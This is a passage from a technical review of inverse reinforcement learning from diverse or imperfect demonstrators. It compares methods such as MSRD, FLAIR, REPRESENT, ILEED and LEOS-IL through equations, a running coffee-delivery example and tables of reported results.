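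Better starting points can reduce the risk of local optima. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) starts EM from a clustering of the recordings by their features. EM methods have also tended to need discrete states and a small set of features. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) adapts the approach to continuous data about students and patients, which can have hundreds of features.

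### One goal in two groups

Whether people who share a goal end up in the same group depends on which features define the reward. If the features are spills, delivery time and a full cup on the counter, carriers who pass the stool on the left and carriers who pass it on the right can have the same reward. If the features include the side on which they pass, the model can fit the data better with a separate reward for each side. People who use different strategies to deliver coffee are then grouped as if they had different goals.

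People with the same goal can also differ in how consistently they pursue it. Suppose two carriers both value going around a wet patch at 1, but one has $\beta=2$ and goes around 88% of the time, while the other has $\beta=0.5$ and goes around 62% of the time. A model that fixes $\beta=1$ would fit rewards of 2 and 0.5 and might put the carriers in different groups.

Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, address this by giving each recording both a reward $f_k$ and a temperature $\lambda_h$, which is the inverse of $\beta$:

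$$P(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\omega_{kh}\,P(\tau\mid f_k,\lambda_h)$$

where $\omega_{kh}$ is the share of each combination. Every reward can occur with every temperature, so people with the same goal can differ in consistency without needing separate rewards. In simulations, this model classified recordings better than one with a common temperature and the same number of components. The researchers also applied it to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. They chose the numbers with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, and it favoured four rewards and three temperatures.

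Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a known environment and under certain conditions, long enough recordings can determine the rewards, the temperatures and the number of each. One condition fixes the overall size of every reward, because halving a reward changes behaviour in the same way as doubling the temperature. Someone who cares less about everything therefore appears more random in the model. Behaviour that looks random may also be exploration. Storks with higher temperatures tended to be farther ahead on the route, and earlier research suggests that the birds in front search for rising air and those behind follow them.

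*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) clusters the recordings before learning any rewards. A network learns to place similar recordings close together, an algorithm finds communities among neighbouring recordings, and ordinary IRL then fits a reward to each community. The method grouped recordings and recovered rewards better than a successor to InfoGAIL, without needing the number of groups in advance. Mone and colleagues deliberately allow different strategies for the same task to count as different groups, so their method may find the left and right routes, but it is not designed to identify the goal behind both.

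### From groups to a library of strategies

People do not always fall into separate groups. A table-tennis player may hit a stroke between a topspin and a lob. Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022), in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, introduced DMSRD, which keeps a library of strategies and describes other behaviour as mixtures of them. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, developed it into FLAIR. Both systems handle demonstrations one at a time:

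1. The system draws many random sets of weights $w_j$ that add up to one. For each set, it runs a simulation in which the action is the weighted average of the library policies' actions, $a=\sum_j w_ja_j$.
2. It keeps the weights whose simulated states are closest to the demonstrated ones, as measured by KL divergence.
3. If the divergence is below a threshold $\epsilon$, it stores the weights and adds no strategy.
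4. Otherwise, it trains a new reward and policy on the demonstration, and adds them to the library only if they fit better than the mixture.

Averaging actions could again steer the robot into the stool. The simulation reduces this risk somewhat, because a robot following the averaged actions would visit different states from a carrier who walked past.

Jayanthi and colleagues tested DMSRD on a larger scale with 100 synthetic demonstrations, presenting five from base policies first and then 95 from random mixtures of those policies. They report that DMSRD identified seven strategies, but this is the average of two runs, which found five and nine. The demonstrations were also the kind of mixture that the method assumes, so the test provides little evidence about how many strategies it would find among 100 people.

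Using the same kind of test, FLAIR produced 17 strategies for balancing a pendulum, 10 for landing a spacecraft and 6 for a two-legged walker, again from five base policies. The researchers tuned the threshold by hand, to 1.0, 40 and 8 respectively. A stricter threshold accepts fewer mixtures and gives the system more chances to add strategies, so the library's size depends partly on how precise a match the developer wants. The order of the demonstrations also matters, because neither system reconsiders earlier ones when it adds a strategy. Both teams warn that unrepresentative early demonstrations can limit what the library can describe.

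FLAIR also worked on demonstrations from people. To build the library, one person guided a robot arm through four table-tennis strokes (push, slice, topspin and lob). Twenty-eight others then demonstrated their preferred stroke, and FLAIR chose the closest of 20 ready-made mixtures for each person. On a scale from 24 to 120, participants gave these mixtures an average of 96.6 for matching their style, compared with 90.0 for policies trained from scratch and 70.3 for the worst-matching mixtures. But the researchers had taught everyone the same four strokes beforehand, which probably made their preferences easier to match, and training from scratch was limited to 20 attempts.

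### A separate combination for each person

Tran and colleagues dispense with groups and give each known person their own combination of $k$ shared patterns. The policy of person $i$ is

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)\Big)$$

where $\phi_j$ is a pattern that everyone shares and $W_{ij}$ is how strongly person $i$ follows it. The method converts each pattern into a reward, then combines these rewards with the same weights. The expensive step therefore runs $k$ times, however many people there are.

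Sharing patterns also helps the method estimate how someone would value situations that only other people encountered. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards in such situations, for 128 simulated people who each made 500 decisions.

| Method | Highway driving | Collecting coloured objects | Choosing recommended items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of four patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
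| Four groups found by EM | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Separate reward for each person | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Groups did as well as combinations in the driving task but much worse in the other two. The simulated people's true rewards were combinations of four hidden preferences, which suits the new method. Tran and colleagues have not yet tested it on real behaviour. Researchers must also choose the number of patterns, but a wrong number matters less than it does with groups. Too few patterns reduced accuracy gradually, and too many did little harm.

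The method still needs varied people in each kind of situation. If only hurried carriers use the back corridor, their recordings may not show how careful carriers would behave there.

As with style codes, the patterns can be scrambled without changing any policy, so there may be no single pattern that represents what everybody wants. Separate groups also have no shared part that could represent a common goal. All four Mario players tried to reach the end of the level, but this goal had to be learned separately from each group's recordings, and one group had only a single run. DMSRD and FLAIR avoid this by adding a reward that all strategies share, which can be learned from every strategy in the library.

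## Splitting the reward into a shared part and a personal part

To give different strategies a common goal, a learner can build each strategy's reward from two parts:

$$R_i(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\alpha_i\,S_i(s,a)$$

Here $R_0$ is the task reward shared by all strategies, $S_i$ is a reward specific to strategy $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. The labels on the recordings determine what counts as a "strategy", which may be a technique or a person. For the coffee carriers, $R_0$ should reward a full cup on the counter, while $S_i$ should reward a particular route or a tap. A developer who only wants the coffee delivered could train a robot on $R_0$, and one who wants the robot to imitate carrier $i$ could train it on $R_i$.

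### How MSRD learns both parts

Chen, Paleja and colleagues introduced this model in 2020 as Multi-Strategy Reward Distillation (MSRD), and Chen (2020), in *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, describes it at greater length. MSRD builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which resembles GAIL but puts an explicit reward inside the classifier. Each strategy has its own policy $\pi_i$ and its own classifier:

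$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{e^{R_i(s,a)}}{e^{R_i(s,a)}+\pi_i(a\mid s)}$$

The classifier treats an action as demonstrated if its reward is high compared with the policy's probability of taking it.

Chen first considers giving each strategy a complete reward network $R_i$, with a penalty that pulls it towards a separate network for $R_0$. This would be slow, because at the start the penalty pulls every strategy towards a network that has learned nothing. MSRD instead adds $R_0$ and $S_i$ together to make $R_i$, so recordings of every strategy train $R_0$ directly. The distance from $R_i$ to $R_0$ is now just the size of $\alpha_iS_i$, and the reward networks maximise

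$$\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\big[\log D_i\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[\log(1-D_i)\big]-\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[\|S_i(s,a)\|_2\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the demonstrations of strategy $i$. Training goes through the strategies in turn and repeats these steps for each:

1. Run $\pi_i$ to collect some trajectories, and draw the same number from $\mathcal{D}_i$.
2. Use both sets to update $R_0$ and $S_i$.
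3. Score the policy's own trajectories with the new $R_i$.
4. Update $\pi_i$ by reinforcement learning so that it earns more of this reward.

The weight $\alpha_i$ may affect how training proceeds, but not which solution is best. Chen expects a larger $\alpha_i$ to give the strategy more influence and also to penalise it more, but the two effects cancel in this formula. Behaviour depends only on the product $\alpha_iS_i$, and for a single number the penalty is $|\alpha_iS_i|$, so doubling $\alpha_i$ and halving $S_i$ changes neither the behaviour nor the penalty.

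### Tests in simulation and at a table-tennis table

In the first two tests, the demonstrators were programs that Chen trained on the true task reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from one another. Twenty programs balanced a pendulum on a cart, mostly by holding it at different angles. Two moved a one-legged robot forward, one by hopping and the other by crawling. Chen then generated new runs of varying quality and compared each run's learned task reward with its true task reward.

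On the pendulum, MSRD's $R_0$ had a correlation of 0.998 with the true reward, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward. On the one-legged robot, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. Chen rescaled the rewards to between 0 and 1 separately for each strategy before comparing them, so if $R_0$ gave hopping a constant bonus over crawling, it would not affect these correlations.

The strategy rewards were less accurate. Over the 20 pendulum strategies, the average correlation between $S_i$ and the program's true preference was 0.78. AIRL rewards trained on one strategy at a time reached 0.64, and the difference is barely significant in a one-sided test. The comparison also favours MSRD, because a reward trained on one strategy has to include the task as well, which $S_i$ can leave out. Sixteen of the 20 strategy rewards scored their own strategy's runs highest.

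With the cart still and the pendulum not turning, $R_0$ peaked when the pendulum was nearly upright. One strategy reward favoured leaning left and another favoured leaning right. The split worked partly because the 20 programs did not all lean the same way. If they had all leaned left, the easiest way to fit them would have been to put that preference in $R_0$.

In a test with people, Chen asked ten students to guide a robot arm through forehand and backhand versions of three table-tennis strokes (push, slice and topspin), and kept only recordings in which the arm returned the ball and the movement looked like the assigned stroke. After about 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The true reward is unknown here, so Chen checked $R_0$ by altering the data from nine successful demonstrations to show the ball failing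 to return. This lowered the average task reward from 1.48 to 1.28.

These results show that $R_0$ responded to whether the ball came back, at least for demonstrations like those in training. Chen gives no results for another method on the robot. The labels were for strokes, not people, and every student performed every stroke. The experiment therefore separated the task from an assigned technique and did not test whether $S_i$ can capture one person's habits.

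Later tests by some of the same researchers were less favourable to MSRD. In their work on FLAIR, Chen and colleagues trained each method on ten demonstrations generated by programs. MSRD's policies earned much less task reward than AIRL's on landing a spacecraft (−9,895 against −7,418) and on a two-legged walker (−74,166 against −30,637), but slightly more on the pendulum. Chen and colleagues point out that nothing in MSRD's objective encourages the strategy rewards to differ from one another.

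### Why behaviour does not determine the split

Take any function $h(s,a)$, add it to the task reward, and subtract $h/\alpha_i$ from each strategy reward:

$$(R_0+h)+\alpha_i\Big(S_i-\frac{h}{\alpha_i}\Big)=R_0+\alpha_iS_i$$

Every combined reward stays the same, so every policy does too. If $h$ is a bonus for tapping, tapping becomes part of the task, and each carrier who doesn't tap is assigned a personal dislike of tapping that exactly cancels the bonus. If $h=-R_0$, the task reward is zero, and wanting a full cup on the counter becomes a personal preference that every carrier happens to have. No amount of data can rule out either version.

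Behaviour does not determine the combined rewards either. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour in one known environment determines a reward only up to a state-dependent potential. Ignoring discounting, a learner could give a carrier one point for arriving at the stool and take it away when the carrier leaves, without changing the best route. If it did this for one carrier but not another, their learned rewards would differ at the stool even though both people want the same thing, and the method would have to attribute that difference to task or style.

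The data fix neither choice, so the penalty on $S_i$ has to make the first one.

### One tapper among five carriers

Suppose the learner has assigned tapping a value of 0 for four carriers and 5 for the fifth. If the shared value is $c$, the personal parts are $-c$ for the first four and $5-c$ for the tapper. A weak penalty, which only chooses between equally good fits, then picks $c$ by minimising one of these sums:

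$$4c^2+(5-c)^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad4|c|+|5-c|$$

The squared penalty is smallest at $c=1$, the average of the five values, and the absolute penalty at $c=0$, their median.

| Learned values for tapping | Shared value, squared penalty | Shared value, absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a shared value of 1 for tapping, a robot that maximises $R_0$ will tap on every delivery if the tap loses it less than one point, although four of the five carriers had no interest in tapping. The absolute penalty keeps a minority habit out of $R_0$ but includes a majority habit at full strength. When everybody taps, both penalties make tapping part of the task, because a personal part of zero always gives the smallest penalty.

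As printed, MSRD's penalty is an absolute value, because Chen writes the norm of a single number without squaring it. But Chen also calls the penalty "L2-regularization", which usually means squaring. Chen and colleagues repeat the unsquared formula for FLAIR, and their public code comes in two versions. Anyone who relies on $R_0$ to leave out minority habits should therefore check that the version they use doesn't square the output.

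A penalty on the shared part changes the result again. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits the rewards that different users assign to a language model's answers, with squared penalties on both parts. If the two penalties have equal weight, the shared value is half the average. The shared value for tapping is then 0.5 if one person in five taps and 2.5 if all five do, so half of the reward for a habit everyone has ends up in the personal parts.

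### Where the penalty applies

MSRD adds another complication because it measures the penalty on each policy's own runs. Once a policy matches its demonstrator, the best classifier outputs one half everywhere. The formula for $D_i$ then gives $e^{R_i}=\pi_i$, so a flexible enough reward becomes $R_i(s,a)=\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$.

Suppose the tapper taps on 99% of deliveries and each of the others on 1%. The learned value of tapping is then $\ln0.99\approx-0.01$ for the tapper and $\ln0.01\approx-4.6$ for the others, and these two values are swapped for not tapping. If every carrier counted equally, the median would be −4.6 for tapping and −0.01 for not tapping, and $R_0$ would strongly discourage the tap.

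But the four non-tappers' policies hardly ever tap. Over one delivery each, they contribute a total of 0.04 taps to the penalty, while the tapper contributes 0.99. The weighted median for tapping is therefore the tapper's value, −0.01, so $R_0$ is the same for tapping and not tapping.

That is the right answer for a harmless habit, but it also means that $R_0$ tends to score whatever any strategy regularly does as acceptable. If one carrier always put the cup down on the stool instead of the counter, $R_0$ might score the stool as highly as the counter. This calculation assumes unlimited data and a weak penalty, so a trained network may behave differently, but it shows that a split can depend on where the penalty applies as well as on its shape.

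### Learning the split from poor demonstrations

MSRD assumes that everyone performs the task nearly as well as possible. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) drops that assumption. Its method, REPRESENT, deliberately degrades performance to try to learn what good performance looks like.

It first trains a noisy version of AIRL on each strategy, which gives an initial reward and an initial policy. It then makes the policy take random actions some of the time, at different noise levels $\eta$, and scores the results with the initial reward. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

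$$\sigma_i(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}}+y_0$$

This step comes from an earlier method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), which Chen's thesis also describes. D-REX, which came before SSRR, used only the ranking and treated runs with less noise as better. Chen shows that for three noise levels, D-REX's ranking loss places the middle run exactly halfway between the other two. In seven Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, however, performance often collapsed within a narrow range of noise, which varied by task, rather than falling evenly. With only four parameters, the S-shaped curve can follow this collapse while smoothing out errors in the initial reward.

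REPRESENT then trains a shared network and one network per strategy on all the curves together, by minimising

$$\sum_i\left(\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t\big(R_0+S_i\big)-\sigma_i(\eta)\Big)^2\Big]+\lambda_2L_{\text{size}}(S_i)+\lambda_3L_{\text{disc}}\right)$$

The first term makes each noisy run's total reward match the curve. If deliveries with 50% noise score 3 on the curve, $R_0+S_i$ should add up to about 3 over such a run. The second term keeps the strategy rewards small, as in MSRD.

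The third term is meant to keep the strategies distinguishable, and comes from FLAIR. If $S_j(\tau)$ is the total strategy reward of trajectory $\tau$, FLAIR's version is

$$\sum_n\big(e^{S_j(\tau_n)}-w_{nj}\,e^{S_j(\tau_j)}\big)^2$$

where $\tau_j$ is the model example of strategy $j$, and $w_{nj}$ is the share of strategy $j$ in demonstration $n$. For an example of a different strategy, $w_{nj}=0$, so the loss is lowest when $S_j$ scores that example as low as possible. In FLAIR's pendulum test, strategy rewards trained without this term could not tell the strategies apart.

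The loss as printed in REPRESENT leaves out the weights, so it is zero when strategy $i$'s reward scores every strategy's demonstrations equally. Minimizing it would pull the strategies together. Xue and colleagues describe the opposite effect, so the printed formula probably contains a mistake.

### What REPRESENT achieved

Xue and colleagues stopped training their demonstrator programs early to make them mediocre, and used two strategies per task. The table shows the correlation between learned and true task rewards on new runs. SSRR and D-REX have no shared part, so their correlations use the reward learned from both strategies' demonstrations pooled together.

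| Method | One-legged robot | Two-legged runner | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPRESENT, shared reward | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MSRD, shared reward | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.30 |
| SSRR, pooled | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.27 |
| D-REX, pooled | 0.65 | 0.78 | −0.39 |

MSRD's task reward had a correlation of 0.94 in Chen's test of the one-legged robot, where the demonstrators were good. The drop to 0.55 suggests that MSRD depends heavily on the demonstrators' skill, though the two tests differed in other ways. Pooling also caused much of SSRR's poor results. When SSRR trained on one strategy at a time, its correlations on the first two tasks were between 0.91 and 0.93, close to REPRESENT's.

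Xue and colleagues also report how the two combined rewards correlate with the true task reward. On the one-legged robot, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.96, hardly different from 0.95 for $R_0$ alone. These results show that the combined rewards stay close to the task, but they provide little evidence about whether $S_1$ and $S_2$ represent the two styles.

New policies trained on the rewards give a more demanding test:

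| Task | Demonstrations (strategies 1 and 2) | Policy trained on $R_0$ | Policy trained on $R_1$ | Policy trained on $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot | 1,198 and 1,588 | 1,692 | 1,316 | 2,893 |
| Two-legged runner | 1,243 and 1,173 | 3,540 | 3,930 | 3,861 |
| Double pendulum | 862 and 1,218 | 9,351 | 9,351 | 9,350 |
| Moving a kettle | −123 and −174 | −106 | −122 | −169 |

Every policy outperformed its demonstrators, some by a wide margin. MSRD's policies performed near the demonstrators' level on the first two tasks and failed on the double pendulum.

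The table also casts doubt on the split. On the one-legged robot, the policy trained on strategy 2's combined reward earned 71% more task reward than the policy trained on $R_0$, which should have earned the most if $R_0$ measured the task and nothing else. Either $S_2$ contains something useful for the task, or reinforcement learning happens to work better with $R_2$. Removing the penalty on the size of $S_i$ raised the $R_0$ policy's score from 1,692 to 1,785 and lowered both strategies' scores. The difference is small and may be chance, but it gives no evidence that the penalty made $R_0$ a purer measure of the task.

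Only the kettle task used human demonstrations. The experimenters steered a simulated robot arm from a keyboard and pushed the kettle by either its body or its handle. In this task the shared reward did produce the best policy, while the combined rewards barely improved on the demonstrations. Another test used three strategies on the two-legged runner, and all the resulting policies again beat the demonstrators. Xue and colleagues have not tried the method on a physical robot or with more than three strategies.

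Noise can't always separate habits from skill, because random actions interrupt a carrier's tap as well as their grip on the cup. Runs with little noise therefore contain more completed taps and score higher on the curve. If every carrier taps, the shared network can learn that tapping is part of doing well.

### What the additive model assumes

Within a single environment, any set of rewards $R_i$ satisfies the additivity assumption, because for any choice of $R_0$ the differences $S_i = R_i - R_0$ can serve as the personal parts. The assumption matters when a developer removes $S_i$ and expects optimizing the remainder to accomplish the task.

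As with majority votes, that can fail when parts of a style depend on one another. Suppose one carrier uses a lid and walks fast, another leaves the lid off and walks slowly, and neither ever spills. If the first carrier's reward gives 2 points each for the lid and for speed, and the second's gives −2 for each, a squared penalty sets both shared values to 0. A robot trained on $R_0$ could then leave the lid off and walk fast. Only a penalty for spilling would prevent this, and the recordings contain no spills from which to learn one.

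A sum also lets a strong enough preference outweigh the task. With 10 points for a full cup and 12 for arriving quickly, the best policy may be to run and spill. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead models what people share as hard constraints, which no preference can outweigh, and gives each hidden type of demonstrator its own preference weights. Hard constraints suit rules such as keeping clear of a wall better than goals that people achieve to different degrees.

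MSRD, DROID and REPRESENT also need a label for each demonstration's strategy. Chen calls this "one clear drawback" of MSRD, since a recording may mix several strategies in proportions that are hard to judge. FLAIR infers the proportions instead. If demonstrations are labeled by person, and someone sometimes passes the stool on the left and sometimes on the right, that person's $S_i$ has to cover both routes, and the split can't show that they are alternatives.

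The penalty assumes that demonstrators put the task before their style. Chen justifies it by arguing that people with different preferences still prioritize achieving the goal. A beginner who concentrates on not dropping the cup, or a careless carrier who mainly wants to finish, breaks this assumption. If most demonstrators are like this, whatever they have in common still goes into $R_0$, whether or not it is the goal.

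### Evidence that the shared reward transfers

A high correlation between a learned reward and the true one on runs from the same environment is weak evidence that the learned reward will work in another environment. It does not even reliably predict how well a policy will do in the same environment. On the double pendulum, SSRR's reward for strategy 1 had an average correlation of 0.43 with the true one, yet policies trained on it reached 9,290, nearly the best score. D-REX's pooled reward for the one-legged robot had a correlation of 0.65, but its policies scored about 1. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the most reward, so it can find errors in the learned reward that a fixed set of test runs misses.

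Another concern with MSRD's formula is that a reward equal to $\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$ describes what carriers did in one room. Steering around the stool earns a high reward because people did it, and may still earn one after somebody moves the stool.

Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DROID*, came closer to testing transfer. They applied the additive split to 37 specialists who plan routes for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars, with 117 Martian days for training and 37 for testing. DROID learns from recordings alone and splits the estimated long-term value of each action as well as the reward. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned rewards and had them plan across the unseen terrain. These policies ended an average of 0.43 units from the goal, compared with 0.68 for the next best method, which learned a separate reward for each planner, and 1.27 for an offline version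 of MSRD.

The method showed no such advantage in the same test on balancing a pole. The policies it learned followed held-out demonstrations no more closely than other methods' policies did, although its policies gave the demonstrated actions somewhat higher probability.

The rover results are encouraging for learned rewards in general, but Jayanthi and colleagues report no policy trained on $R_0$ alone. For one randomly chosen day, they show that $R_0$ was high near the goal, while the planner's own reward favoured the midpoint of the route. It is also unclear how much personal style there was to remove. Each planner contributed only two to five days, on different terrain. Of the 666 pairs of planners, only seven differed significantly in their routes, and five of those seven involved the same person.

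Eldagla and colleagues tested transfer to new people instead of new places, using choices between a language model's answers. Their shared reward predicted the choices of 60 users who were not in the training data about 3 percentage points better than the reward model they started from. It did about as well on these new users as on the users it had trained on. Fitting a personal part to each new user never helped, even with 50 choices per person.

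Eldagla and colleagues also switched off the personal parts of the reward for the original users, and accuracy hardly changed. This could mean that the users have no stable personal preferences of this kind, or that the method cannot find them. To check, the researchers invented users with known, conflicting preferences. The reward learned for each invented user predicted that user's choices 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single reward shared by everyone. The method can therefore find strong preferences, though it may miss weaker ones.

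The same kind of check would work for robots. Researchers could ask two of ten carriers to tap the cup in one kitchen, learn the split, and freeze $R_0$. They would then train a new policy on $R_0$ alone in a second kitchen, with the stool and the counter in different places. $R_0$ would pass only if the robot delivered full cups there without tapping, and did so more reliably than robots trained on a pooled reward or on any one carrier's $R_i$. Repeating the experiment with eight tappers would show whether $R_0$ represents the task or only what most carriers do.

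## Telling low skill from a different style

Most methods that separate personal styles assume every demonstrator is competent. If some are beginners, the learner also has to work out whether an unusual action is a mistake or another way of doing the task. It's often impossible to tell from the recordings, because in both cases the person acts differently from everyone else.

### Agreement with the majority

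Suppose four carriers pass the stool on the right, steering at +1. A fifth, who is left-handed, passes safely on the left, steering at −1. A sixth is a beginner who steers at 0 and walks into the stool. The average of the six is 0.5. The left-hander's squared distance from this average is 2.25, while the beginner's is 0.25, the same as for the four who pass on the right. A filter that removes whoever is furthest from the average would discard the left-hander's safe demonstration and keep the beginner's collision.

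Real filters are less crude, but some use the same idea. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) treats a demonstration as bad if it is inconsistent with most of the others, and assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. The method gives a low weight to recordings with unusual actions, paths or end points, then divides each recording into subtasks and drops the most unusual of those. It raised a real robot arm's success rate from 15% to 70% on a task that involved putting an object in a drawer and closing it. Two of the researchers made the bad recordings for that test by imitating common mistakes.

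They also checked whether the first stage accepts different strategies. Of 60 recordings, 20 picked up a pot by its left handle, 20 used the right handle, and 20 contained errors. The method flagged all the errors and kept both grips. However, the two grips were equally common, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a grip that appears in only three of 60 recordings. In another recording, the robot nudged a coffee pod upright after a poor grasp. This useful correction got a high strangeness score because the dataset contained few like it.

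Some quality measures don't depend on a majority. *SynIL* (2026) describes recent methods that score how smooth a movement is or predict how far the task has progressed. But a smoothness score has its own bias, since a careful person who stops to steady the cup could score lower.

### ILEED: low skill as random choice

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use the demonstrators' names to estimate their skill. In their method, ILEED, the skill of person $i$ in state $s$ is

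$$q_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)^\top\omega_i\big)$$

where $f(s)$ describes which abilities the state calls for, $\omega_i$ describes how much of each ability the person has, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The person's policy is then a mixture of the best policy $\pi^*$ and a uniformly random choice among the $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=q_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-q_i(s)}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

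ILEED learns $\pi^*$ and each demonstrator's skill together by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. For continuous actions such as steering, $\pi^*$ is a mixture of bell curves, and low skill makes every curve wider.

In an example by Beliaev and colleagues, the best policy chooses three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. One person follows this policy exactly, and another chooses the same actions 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, which corresponds to a skill of about one seventh. Behaviour cloning learns the average of the two (60%, 20% and 20%), while ILEED can recover the more skilled person's policy.

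The method did well when errors really were random. On a simulated obstacle course where only one of ten demonstrators was competent, it earned a reward of 0.91, while behaviour cloning earned 0.18. On human recordings of the square-nut task, it averaged 66.4% success over seven combinations of operators, while a recurrent network without skill estimates averaged 61.6%. With data from all six operators, both methods reached 78.0%. In chess endgames, the estimated skill of five groups of players rose with their ratings, but only from 0.921 to 0.933.

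Only one of the experiments let skill vary by state, because doing so hadn't improved performance in the others. In that experiment, three simulated demonstrators each knew one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED combined their abilities and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator.

The formula cannot represent a competent person who does something different. Suppose five carriers choose between left and right, and only the left-hander goes left. If $\pi^*$ always goes right, the probability of the left-hander's choice is $(1-q)/2$, which is largest when $q=0$. This solution also fits the whole group best, so ILEED would treat the left-hander as choosing at random, even though they went left every time. If a group of carriers were evenly split, always going left and always going right would fit equally well, and the starting values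 would determine which half counted as unskilled.

If skill can vary by state, the left-hander is misjudged only at the stool. A single skill value for the whole task spreads the error to every state. Suppose the left-hander makes the same choice as everyone else in nine of ten such decisions. The best estimate of that person's skill is then 0.8, because $(1+0.8)/2=0.9$. A beginner who spills the coffee through one wrong decision in ten also gets 0.8.

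The version for continuous steering can do better, because $\pi^*$ can keep a separate bell curve for the left route, but this depends on how precisely people steer. With routes at −1 and +1 and skill estimated separately at the stool, keeping the second curve fits better if the standard deviation within each route is below about 0.16. Above that, treating the left-hander as a very erratic person who is trying to go right fits better.

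Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not determine the best policy. Suppose every carrier goes right 80% of the time. They could all be fully skilled and follow a policy that goes left 20% of the time. They could also all have a skill of 0.6 under a policy that always goes right, and choose at random the other 40% of the time, since $0.6+0.4/2=0.8$. The left route is a legitimate alternative in the first case but a mistake in the second. The researchers prove that the policy is unique under certain conditions, including that the learner already knows which abilities each state requires.

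Human mistakes also tend to follow patterns. *AWLS* (2026) points out that adding noise to a good policy's actions does not reproduce the hesitation, repeated grasps, indirect paths and pauses of real operators. REPRESENT has the same weakness because it also relies on random actions.

### LEOS-IL: one good and one bad behaviour

*Imitating the Imperfect* allows mistakes to have a pattern, but assumes that everyone makes the same kind. Its method, LEOS-IL, models the state-action pairs of person $i$ as a mixture of a good behaviour $G$ and a bad behaviour $B$:

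$$P_i(s,a)=\alpha_i\,G(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,B(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the person's skill, the share of their pairs that come from $G$. The only labels are the demonstrators' names, so LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict who produced each pair. Let $x$ be the probability that a pair is good, judged against a reference collection that is half good and half bad, and let $\mu_i$ be person $i$'s share of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

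$$P(i\mid s,a)=\frac{\mu_i\big[\alpha_i x+(1-\alpha_i)(1-x)\big]}{\sum_j\mu_j\big[\alpha_j x+(1-\alpha_j)(1-x)\big]}$$

Suppose two carriers with skills of 0.9 and 0.1 supply equal amounts of data. If the classifier gives the better carrier a 90% chance of having produced a pair, $x$ must be 1. A 50% chance means $x=0.5$, and a 10% chance means $x=0$. If both carriers had the same skill, the formula would give 50% for every $x$, so we couldn't use the names to infer quality.

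Neither the skills nor the scores are known at the start, so LEOS-IL estimates them in alternation:

1. It gives each person a random skill between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. It trains a network to output the $x$ for each pair that makes the formula predict the demonstrators' names as well as possible.
3. It counts a pair as good if $x>0.5$, and sets each person's skill to the share of their pairs that count as good.
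4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and starts again with new random skills if everyone's estimate ends up nearly the same.

Replacing every $x$ with $1-x$ and every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the procedure can't distinguish good from bad on its own. An expert has to check a few labels, and LEOS-IL reverses all the labels if most of the checked ones are wrong. The main experiments used five checks, but one worked about as well.

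The robot then practises in simulation with $-\log(1-x)$ as its reward. Meanwhile, the scoring network continues to train, using the robot's own attempts as examples of bad behaviour.

The tests used six artificial demonstrators. Each supplied 5,000 pairs from an early and a final version of the same trained program, in proportions that varied by demonstrator. Skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other. The table shows average rewards for four simulated robots.

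| Robot and skill range | ILEED | Best baseline | LEOS-IL | GAIL, given only the good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1–0.9 | 1,428 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Half-cheetah, 0.1–0.9 | 1,526 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, 0.1–0.9 | 17 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker, 0.1–0.9 | 440 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, 0.05–0.15 | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Half-cheetah, 0.05–0.15 | 3,768 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
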